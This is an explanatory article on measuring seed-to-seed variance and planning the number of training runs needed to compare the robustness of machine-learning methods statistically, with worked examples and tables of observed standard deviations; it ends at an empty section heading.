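# Statistical power and significance tests for comparing the robustness of training methods across random seeds

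## What does it mean for one training method to be more robust than another?

Robustness is a trained model's ability to keep making correct predictions when its inputs differ from its training data. The inputs may differ unintentionally, as when a model trained on one hospital's images is used on images from another hospital's scanner. Researchers call this distribution shift. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the inputs to make the model fail. To make models more robust, researchers add distorted images to the training data, collect more varied examples or change the quantity that training minimizes. Here, a training method means the whole training procedure, including its architecture, data and settings.

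A run is one execution of a training method from start to finish, and it produces one trained model and one score. Two runs of the same method rarely produce the same model, because a neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Changing only the seed changes the score, sometimes by a lot. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the best and worst of ten seeds differed by 83 percentage points on a measure of provable robustness.

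A claim that method A is more robust than method B therefore compares two distributions of runs, but the experimenter sees only a few runs from each. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to conclude that recipe B is worse because recipe A scored x and B scored y. This assumes that a second run of A would score x again. The paper treats a change of seed as the control condition because it shows seed noise, which is how much scores differ when the method stays the same. A gain is within seed noise if two sets of runs of one method would often differ by as much.

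### Methods and models

"A is more robust than B" can mean that method A scores higher than method B on average over all the runs they could produce. It can also mean that one existing model trained with A scores higher than one trained with B. Papers often show that the claim holds for the models and then assert it for the methods.

Comparing two trained models and comparing two training methods are both legitimate. A hospital choosing between two finished models needs to know which one is better, and the other models that the same methods might have produced don't matter to that choice. Anyone who plans to train a new model, or who wants to know whether an idea works, needs to compare the methods.

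Leaderboards blur the distinction between a training method and a single model trained with it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. It lists entries under the heading "Method", but each row gives the score of one trained model. The top two entries for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, scored 66.56% and 65.87%. These scores compare two models under the attacks known at the time, but they don't show whether new runs of the two methods would finish in the same order.

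Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often comparing single models leads to a wrong conclusion about training methods. They took one network for labelling words in text and trained it 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, varying only the random numbers. They then split the models into two groups, treated the groups as if they came from different methods, and compared single models from each group using a significance test, a procedure for judging whether chance could explain a difference. Because both groups came from the same method, a sound comparison of methods should have found a difference in about 5% of cases. The actual figure was 11% to 34%, depending on the task. Picking the best of 50 runs on separate development data before each comparison helped only a little, lowering the range to 9% to 29%.

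The test correctly accounted for the limited number of test sentences, and the two models in a pair often did differ by more than that could explain. The mistake was to treat a difference between two models as a difference between training methods. When Reimers and Gurevych compared 25 runs with another 25, instead of one model with another, the rate fell to about 5% on every task.

The following invented scores will serve as a running example. They give accuracy, in percent, on shifted data for five runs of each method.

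| Method | Scores of the five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57, 66, 67, 69, 71 | 66 | 5.4 |
| B | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 60 | 1.6 |

A's mean is six points higher than B's, but A also has the lowest score of the ten runs, 57. Of the 25 ways to pair one run of A with one run of B, A scores higher in 20, so a researcher who trained each method once would have had a one-in-five chance of reporting B as more robust. A's worst run matters little here because it is only one point below B's worst, but five runs are too few to tell how low A's scores can go.

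Even for methods, "better" has more than one meaning. Reimers and Gurevych give one definition in which A is better than B if its expected score is higher, and another in which A is better if a run of A has a more than even chance of beating a run of B. The ten scores favour A under both definitions, but the two can disagree. If A's worst run had scored 20 instead of 57, A's mean would be 58.6, below B's, and A would still win 20 of the 25 pairings. Most tests that researchers use concern the mean. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) also estimate the average over seeds. They released 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT so that others could study the training procedure rather than a single model it produced.

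Sellam and colleagues also distinguish paired from unpaired comparisons. In a paired design, the researcher changes a given pretrained model and compares the result with the unchanged model, so each score of the new method is matched with a baseline score. An unpaired design, such as a comparison of two different architectures, has no such matches. The running example is unpaired, so A's 57 isn't matched with B's 58.

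### What the score measures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual test for distribution shift. The researcher chooses a data distribution that differs from the training distribution in a specific way, draws a test set from it and averages the model's performance. If performance is measured as the share of correct answers, this average is the model's shifted accuracy. The shift may be synthetic, such as added blur or simulated snow, or natural, such as photographs that other people collected under other conditions.

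A claim that one training method is more robust than another should specify the type of distribution shift, because greater robustness to one type is weak evidence of greater robustness to another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often translated into little or no robustness to natural ones.

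Accuracy under attack has a stricter definition. These attacks, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls evasion attacks, modify an input to a trained model so that it still resembles the original but changes the prediction. (Poisoning attacks tamper with training instead.) Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every modification from an allowed set. In their main CIFAR-10 ranking, that set contains all changes that move each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

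In general, nobody can search the whole set of modifications, so the exact accuracy cannot be computed. Attacks miss some damaging modifications, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, but it is often very loose. If an attack happens to work poorly against method A, A's measured accuracy rises even though A is no more robust. Accuracy on corrupted images does not have this problem because it is an average over types and severities of corruption and involves no search for the worst case.

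A third candidate is the drop, ordinary accuracy minus shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues give an example in which the choice of measure reverses the ranking. One model scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second would be the better one to use on shifted data because its accuracy there is higher, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

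They propose a measure called effective robustness to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fit a trend line through models trained without any special robustness technique. The line predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data, and a model's effective robustness is its distance above the line. They also measure relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data when a technique is added to a given model. The two measures can have opposite signs. On a test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist attacks lay 6.7 points above the trend on average, but the same kind of training lowered one common architecture's accuracy on the altered frames by 8.5 points.

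### Why the drop has its own noise

The drop combines two scores from the same run, and its spread over runs depends on how they move together. Write X for a run's ordinary accuracy and Y for its shifted accuracy. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance is the correlation between X and Y times their standard deviations. Medical statisticians use the same formula when they subtract a patient's score before treatment from the score afterwards. Clifton and Clifton (2019) point out in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that when the correlation is low, the change is noisier than the final score alone.

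Suppose X and Y both have standard deviation σ. If they are uncorrelated, the drop has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, because it includes the noise from both scores. The standard deviation falls to σ at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.45σ at 0.9, because a run that scores above average on one test set then usually does so on the other, and the shared variation cancels in the subtraction.

Ordinary accuracy can be strongly correlated with accuracy on unusual data across different models, but only weakly across seeds of the same model. Taori and colleagues found that, across models ranging from weak to very strong, ordinary accuracy explained 95% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in seed, and the rank correlation between ordinary and ObjectNet accuracy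 was just 0.22, with an interval that included zero. Comparing training methods requires the correlation across seeds, so a researcher has to measure it on models that differ only in seed.

The two standard deviations are rarely equal either. In the same 50 runs, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points for ordinary accuracy and 2.4 points for accuracy on heavily pixelated images. The standard deviation of the drop must then be between 2.3 and 2.5 points, whatever the correlation, so subtracting ordinary accuracy barely changes the spread across seeds. The size of the shift matters too, since variance over seeds grew under larger shifts in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026).

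Clifton and Clifton advise against plain subtraction even where it reduces noise. They prefer to regress the final score on the baseline, because subtraction fixes the slope at one. Effective robustness similarly uses a fitted trend. In medicine, the baseline is measured before treatment, but ordinary accuracy is itself a result of the training method, so correcting for it can remove part of the method's effect. Their advice to choose the outcome before seeing the data, and not by which one is more likely to be significant, applies to both fields.

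### The statistical terms

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) treats each run's score as a random draw from a distribution that belongs to the method. The average of that distribution is the method's true mean, which nobody observes. The mean of a few runs only estimates it, so the estimates for two methods can come out in the wrong order. In the paper's example, which has three runs of each method, the method with the lower true mean has the higher sample mean.

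The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary. For A, the deviations from the mean of 66 are −9, 0, 1, 3 and 5. Their squares add up to 116, dividing by four gives a variance of 29, and its square root is the standard deviation, 5.4. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because runs lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by five would understate the spread. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) notes that with three runs this correction raises the standard deviation by a factor of 1.22.

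The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 2.4 for A and 0.7 for B. Twenty runs of A would probably have a similar standard deviation, near 5.4, but would halve the standard error to 1.2. A "±" in a results table may stand for either the standard deviation or the standard error. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, describes mistaking one for the other as a particularly misleading error.

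The choice also matters for decision rules. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* uses three seeds per model and calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation pooled across the two groups. With three runs each, that threshold is about two and a half standard errors of the difference. Because a standard deviation does not shrink as runs accumulate, the threshold would be about 14 standard errors with 100 runs each, and the rule would miss differences that the data had clearly established.

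A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two methods have the same true mean. The researcher computes a test statistic from the runs, typically the observed difference relative to the noise. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value may mean that the methods differ, or that another assumption failed, for instance because somebody tried several analyses and reported the best.

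The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because it is calculated by assuming that hypothesis is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this misreading, among other errors, in every group from students to teachers of statistics.

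The significance level is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that the researcher fixes in advance. If the p-value falls below it, the researcher declares a difference. Declaring a difference where none exists is a false positive. When the test's assumptions hold, the false positive rate is at most the significance level, but it can be higher when there are few runs and their results don't follow the distribution the test assumes.

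Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. By convention, researchers aim for 80%. A stricter significance level lowers power, while more runs raise it by an amount that can be calculated with a standard formula. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two methods are equally robust, because a test with low power will usually miss a real difference.

Power also depends on the standardized effect, which is the difference between the two true means divided by the run-to-run standard deviation σ. A two-point difference is easy to detect if σ is half a point but very hard to detect if it is ten. When the two methods have different standard deviations, Colas and colleagues replace σ with the square root of the average of the two variances. In the running example this is 4.0, so the estimated standardized effect is 6/4.0 = 1.5. Cochrane mentions a variant that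 divides by the comparison group's standard deviation alone, which would raise the estimate to 3.8 if B were the comparison group.

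## How much does robustness change when only the seed changes?

The standard deviations in the running example, 5.4 points for A and 1.6 for B, are invented. Measured values of σ range from about 0.1 to 18 points, depending on the model, the training and, most of all, the test. The number of runs a comparison needs is calculated from σ, so using a σ from the wrong kind of test can make that number badly wrong.

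### Early measurements

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) reported the best-known early case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times, each time training the already trained model further to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same BERT weights, and only the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples changed.

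On ordinary test data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. A model that uses it will conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

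Even within that group, σ depended on the type of sentence. It was 18 points for sentences with prepositional phrases and 17 for sentences that swap subject and object, but only 1 point for passives. Every model failed on passives, scoring between 0% and 4%. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so the small σ for passives is not evidence of reliability.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the models that did relatively well on the shortcut pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. If runs fall into distinct groups, their scores may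 not follow a bell curve, and σ alone describes them poorly.

D'Amour and colleagues made similar measurements in several fields in 2020. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 and fine-tuned BiT 30 times. BiT is a larger network pretrained on a far bigger image collection. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with σ in brackets. The four corruptions are at their highest severity.

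| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread across seeds was largest under pixelation for ResNet-50 and under altered contrast for BiT. A σ measured on one corruption therefore doesn't apply to another, or even to the same corruption with a different network. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its accuracy didn't consistently vary less from seed to seed.

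The medical results are harder to interpret because the test sets were small. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images against 3,712, but the extra variation was still statistically significant in a test that allowed for the difference in size (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a skin-condition classifier. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could account for most of this, and only one skin type showed signs of a systematic difference (p = 0.03). Another 15 models that predict kidney injury used three network designs with five seeds each, so the variation among them isn't due to seeds alone.

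In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues varied the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the same task McCoy and colleagues used. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but models from different pretraining runs differed systematically on many stress tests.

They report an F statistic, which compares the variation between the five groups with the variation inside them and would be near 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. It was 25 on a test with spelling errors and 5 on HANS. A rough calculation from these values, with 20 runs per group, shows that varying only the fine-tuning seed would understate σ by about a third on the spelling test and a tenth on HANS. These estimates are approximate because there were only five pretraining runs. Still, a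 paper that fine-tunes one public model with many seeds measures only part of the variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together.

### Newer measurements

In the largest recent study, *Measuring deep learning performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting with 100 seeds each, for a total of 18,600 runs. They call a method "robust" if its score barely changes with the seed. Their experiments use ordinary data, with no distribution shift or attack, so the results describe the baseline noise that a robustness study would start from.

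The noise from the seed depends on how long training lasts. Among 100 runs of a small network on CIFAR-10, the best and worst were 11.0 points apart after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and 1.2 points apart after 200. A hundred draws from a normal distribution span about five standard deviations, so the 1.2-point gap suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 points. Longer training doesn't always narrow the gap, though. For a forecasting model called Autoformer, the gap between the best and worst runs tripled between the first epoch and the tenth, and the average error rose too.

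Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable link between mean accuracy and the range across seeds in image classification, so a method's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its σ. A normality test rejected 12 of 28 image distributions, mostly for mild departures, and 59 of 94 forecasting distributions. They counted a run as an outlier if its score lay more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) beyond that middle half. Among models trained from scratch, outliers with unusually bad scores made up about 1% of image runs and 2.8% of forecasting runs. At the 2.8% rate, five runs would contain no such outlier about 87% of the time. In the running example, A's 57 is an outlier by this rule, but five scores are too few to show whether the method produces such scores rarely or regularly.

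Values of σ for accuracy under attack are harder to find. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) compares ways of training classifiers on attacked images when some classes have few examples. Its main results tables give one score per method and no spread. On one dataset, the paper's method scored 18.73% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the closest rival scored 18.58%. We can't tell from these two scores whether the 0.15-point lead exceeds seed noise.

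Their results also show that σ would have to be estimated from runs with the same stopping rule. One rival method scored 35.9% under a simpler attack at its best checkpoint, but 29.4% at the end of training. Provable robustness may vary much more across seeds, given that *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports an 83-point gap between them.

### How much of the spread comes from the test set?

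One seed may score higher than another because it produced a better model, or by chance because of the particular test images used. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that differences in ordinary accuracy between seeds are nearly always due to chance.

Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and some runs exceeded 95%. To test whether their seeds had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

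Jordan explains this by supposing that a model's errors on different images are independent across runs. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. In any one run, the result on that image is then like the toss of a biased coin, with variance εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The error rate on n images is the average of n tosses. If the tosses are independent, their covariances are zero and the variances simply add up:

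Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

An image adds nothing to the sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it adds the most, 0.25, if half the runs get it wrong. In this account, seed noise comes from borderline images. Each run gets a different selection of them wrong, and in a finite test set these differences don't quite cancel out.

The formula predicts a σ of 0.145 points for the CIFAR-10 runs, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan also checked the independence assumption on individual pairs of images. In one pair, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and the other in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and they were in 21.83%. Of almost 50 million pairs, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

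What the formula leaves unexplained is an estimate of how much the models really differ. Call a model's error rate on unlimited data from the same source its true error. Jordan proves that the following is an unbiased estimate of its variance across runs:

Var(true error) ≈ n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

Across the CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation was 0.149 points on the test set and an estimated 0.033 points after removing test-set noise. Test-set noise therefore accounted for about 95% of the observed variance.

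For two-class tasks, the test-set variance between runs can be estimated without repeated runs. When true differences between runs are small, it is roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With a 5% error rate and 2,000 test images, for example, σ is about 0.35 points. The estimate assumes that the runs are collectively calibrated, meaning that if 30% of runs put certain images in a class, about 30% of those images belong there. It closely matched the measured variance on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

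The more familiar binomial formula, p(1 − p)/n for accuracy p, gives too large a value because it treats every image as equally difficult. In practice, many items get the same result whatever the seed. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, 72% of the ordinary test items were right in all 100 runs or wrong in all 100.

Jordan's argument doesn't cover every kind of training. After only 4 epochs on CIFAR-10, σ was 0.56 points, whereas independent errors would have produced 0.22, so those models did differ in quality. Fine-tuning can be unstable too. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. Removing test-set noise cut σ from 0.80 to 0.21 points for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one.

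### Distribution shift makes the differences real

True accuracy varies more between seeds under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on five kinds of images. It was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.071 on a newer set meant to match them. On shifted images, it was 0.179 for ObjectNet, 0.181 for a set that includes many artistic renderings, and 0.257 for sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.257, a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a percentage point.

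D'Amour and colleagues found similar results. They compared the spread in accuracy among their 50 classifiers with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the models. The observed spread was consistent with chance on ordinary images (p = 0.203) but larger than expected by chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

Jordan's formula also limits test-set noise. Since εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is at most 0.25, independent errors cannot produce a σ above 50/√n points. Each ImageNet corruption test has 50,000 images, so the limit is 0.22 points, but the σ for pixelated images was 2.4. On HANS, σ was 12 points, which independent errors could produce only on a test with 17 sentences or fewer. In both cases, the seeds must have produced models whose behavior differs by more than test-set noise.

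A seed that does well under one shift doesn't generally do well under others. Across Jordan's 1,000 runs, accuracy on one image set explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on another for all but one pair of sets. The exception was the pair of sketches and artistic renderings, at 14%, probably because both sets contain many sketch-like images.

Jordan calls the cause unknown, but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). In a simple statistical model, they found that when test data lie outside the range of the training data, a model's behaviour on those data depends more on its starting weights. That would explain why true variation was so much larger on the sketches than on the matching ImageNet set.

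A larger test set would remove most of the spread in ordinary accuracy, which is mainly test-set noise, but hardly any of the spread on pixelated images, which mainly reflects real differences between seeds. More runs reduce the uncertainty of a method's mean score in both cases, because test-set noise also varies from seed to seed. Someone comparing two methods' average scores on a fixed test set should therefore plan with the full observed σ, not the smaller σ of true accuracy. An analysis that also models the individual test items can separate test-set noise from real differences.

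Fixing some of the random choices does little to reduce the variation between runs. In Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when all the random choices did. Changing a single starting weight by a tenth of a percent changed almost as many predictions as using a new seed.

But the training method can change σ. Jordan compared CIFAR-10 training without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) to training with 80% of the data removed. Both averaged 87.5%, but the version without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance. Because many robustness methods work by adding augmentation, the new method and its baseline may well have different values of σ, as A and B do in the running example, so σ needs to be measured for both.

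### Values of σ by kind of measure

The table collects observed standard deviations, including test-set noise, in percentage points.

| Kind of measure | Model and number of runs | σ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Small ResNet, 60,000 | 0.15 | Jordan |
| Ordinary accuracy, ImageNet | ResNet-18, 1,000 | 0.12 | Jordan |
| Natural shift, ObjectNet | ResNet-50, 50; BiT, 30 | 0.2; 0.5 | D'Amour and colleagues |
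| Severe synthetic corruption | ResNet-50, 50; BiT, 30 | 0.3 to 2.4; 0.2 to 1.9 | D'Amour and colleagues |
| Ordinary accuracy, recognizing paraphrases | Smaller and larger BERT, 1,000 each | 0.80; 2.24 | Jordan |
| HANS, pairs where a shortcut fails, by type of shortcut | BERT, 100 | 2 to 12 | McCoy and colleagues |
| HANS, sentences with prepositional phrases where the shortcut fails | BERT, 100 | 18 | McCoy and colleagues |
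| Accuracy under attack | Several methods | Not given in main tables | Cho and colleagues |

A two-point gain would be about 13 standard deviations in the first row, but only a ninth of a standard deviation for the HANS sentences with prepositional phrases.

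## How many runs does a comparison need?

A researcher can calculate the number of runs before training anything. The calculation needs a significance level, a power, the smallest true difference worth detecting and a value for σ. The researcher chooses the first three but has to estimate σ from data.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose two methods have the same σ and each gets n runs. The mean of n runs has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n and a standard error of

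SE = σ√(2/n).

For now, treat σ as known. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is Δ, the observed differences scatter around Δ instead of zero. For 80% of them to pass the cut-off, Δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, and solving for n gives

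n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7(σ/Δ)².

This is the number of runs per method, so the whole experiment takes twice as many. Because the ratio is squared, halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Increasing the power to 90% raises the factor from 15.7 to 21.0, and testing at the 1% level with 80% power raises it to 23.4.

If σ is 4 points and a 3-point gain would matter, the formula gives 15.7 × (4/3)² = 27.9, or 28 runs per method.

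In practice σ is unknown, so the test estimates it from the same runs. It therefore uses a cut-off from the t distribution, which is larger than 1.96 when runs are few. The cut-off is 2.31 with five runs of each method and 2.78 with three. Since it depends on n, software tries one n after another until the power reaches 80%. Adding one run to the formula's result gives nearly the exact count, except when the count is very small.

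| Standardized effect (Δ/σ) | Formula | Exact runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 251.2 | 253 |
| 0.5 | 62.8 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 27.9 | 29 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6 |

The three-point gain with σ = 4 is an effect of 0.75, so it needs 29 runs of each method, or 58 in all.

Simulations by Colas and colleagues agree with these counts. Their simulated t-tests with five runs of each method detected an effect of 2 in 78.8% of cases, just short of the target, so the sixth run is necessary. They recommend about 100 runs for an effect of 0.5, 20 for an effect of 1 and 5 to 10 for an effect of 2. They recommend 100 rather than 64 because they simulated 50 runs, which gave 69% power, and 100 runs, but no number in between.

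### When the two methods have different spreads

If the standard deviations differ, the variance of the difference is (σ_A² + σ_B²)/n, and the formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85(σ_A² + σ_B²)/Δ².

The t cut-off changes too. It depends on a quantity called the degrees of freedom, which is 2(n − 1) when the variances are equal. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give the value to plan with when they are not:

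(n − 1)(σ_A² + σ_B²)²/(σ_A⁴ + σ_B⁴).

In the running example, the variances are 29 for A and 2.5 for the other method. If these were the true values, detecting a six-point difference would take nine runs of each method. The test would then have 9.4 degrees of freedom instead of 16, because almost all the noise comes from A, and only A's nine runs provide much information about it.

It also helps to give the noisier method more runs. For a fixed total, the standard error is smallest when the runs are split in proportion to the standard deviations. With 18 runs, an even split gives a standard error of 1.87 points, while 13 runs for A and 5 for B gives 1.65. This works only if the researcher knows beforehand which method is noisier.

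### What a given number of runs can detect

Often the budget fixes the number of runs, and the useful quantity to calculate is the smallest detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that this number of runs detects with 80% power. The table gives it as a multiple of σ and in percentage points for three values of σ from the previous section: ResNet-50 on ObjectNet (0.2), ResNet-50 on heavily pixelated images (2.4) and BERT on the HANS pairs where a shortcut fails (12).

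| Runs per method | Multiple of σ | ObjectNet | Pixelated images | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 | 68 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 37 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 24 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |

No single number of seeds suits every robustness test. Three runs are plenty to detect a one-point gain on ObjectNet but nearly useless for detecting a five-point gain on HANS. In the example with σ = 4, five runs of each method can reliably detect a difference of about eight points, but would detect the three-point gain only about 18% of the time.

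With one run of each method, the estimate of σ has to come from elsewhere. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, so two runs of the same method differ by more than 1.96 × √2σ = 2.77σ only 5% of the time. With σ = 4, two published single-run scores have to differ by 11 points before seed noise becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold only limits false positives, and the true difference would need to be about 4σ for a pair of single runs to pass it 80% of the time.

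Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, applied this rule to a speech recognition model that they fine-tuned with six seeds, using several measures of how unequal its error rates were across demographic groups. One measure was the gap in error rate between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Its σ was 0.108, so two single-run systems have to differ by more than 0.30 to be distinguished. Another was the ratio of the worst accent group's error rate to the best's. Its σ was 1.219, so detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 94 seeds per system.

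Ginjala and colleagues warn that six runs are enough to estimate these figures only to within an order of magnitude. For some of their measures, the calculated requirement is one seed per system, which is enough only if σ is already known from other runs.

### Which standard deviation belongs in the formula?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculated the number of runs needed when language models are post-trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. With a σ of 5 points, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. The small-sample correction adds about one run to each. Many published gains in that field are around two points, but almost no studies use a hundred seeds.

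The σ in these calculations is the standard deviation across independent runs. Verma lists other standard deviations researchers might have, such as the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set. Researchers can't use either of these to determine how many seeds are enough.

Adding the test set's sampling error to σ is also a mistake when every run uses the same test set, because the observed σ already includes the test-set noise that matters. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 BERT models on a sentiment task, where the binomial formula for test-set noise gave a variance 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. Adding the two variances would have more than quadrupled the required number of runs.

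A larger or repeated evaluation reduces only the part of σ that comes from evaluation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning agents with and without a memory. Detecting a five-point gap in success would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three. These counts imply that about three quarters of the variance is real variation between seeds, so the comparison would need more than 30 seeds even with unlimited evaluation. Yes-or-no outcomes need more seeds. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task at all would take 93 seeds, and a five-point difference would take 369.

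Pairing runs can reduce the number needed by lowering the variance of the difference between methods. If each run of A has a matching run of B and their scores have correlation ρ, the difference within a pair has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The comparison then needs about 15.7(1 − ρ)(σ/Δ)² pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the same rule as n ≈ 8(s/Δ)², where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, and suggests estimating s from about ten seeds.

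However, giving two methods the same seed number doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, each with ten pairs matched by seed, Knopov and Shvai found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish these correlations from zero, but neither suggests that matching seeds would have reduced the number of runs needed. The correlation was 0.48 across 25 pairs of language models that shared a pretraining run but used different learning rates for fine-tuning. Pairing probably helps mainly when the two methods share something substantial, like a pretrained model.

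The last option is to make training less variable. Verma reports that storing model weights in a four-bit format cut σ to about a third, which lowered the number of runs required in one case from 56 to 6 or 7. But the number format is part of the training method, so changing it also changes what the experiment compares. Verma had concluded from one seed that the four-bit version performed as well as the original, but later retracted that claim.

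### Why a small pilot misleads

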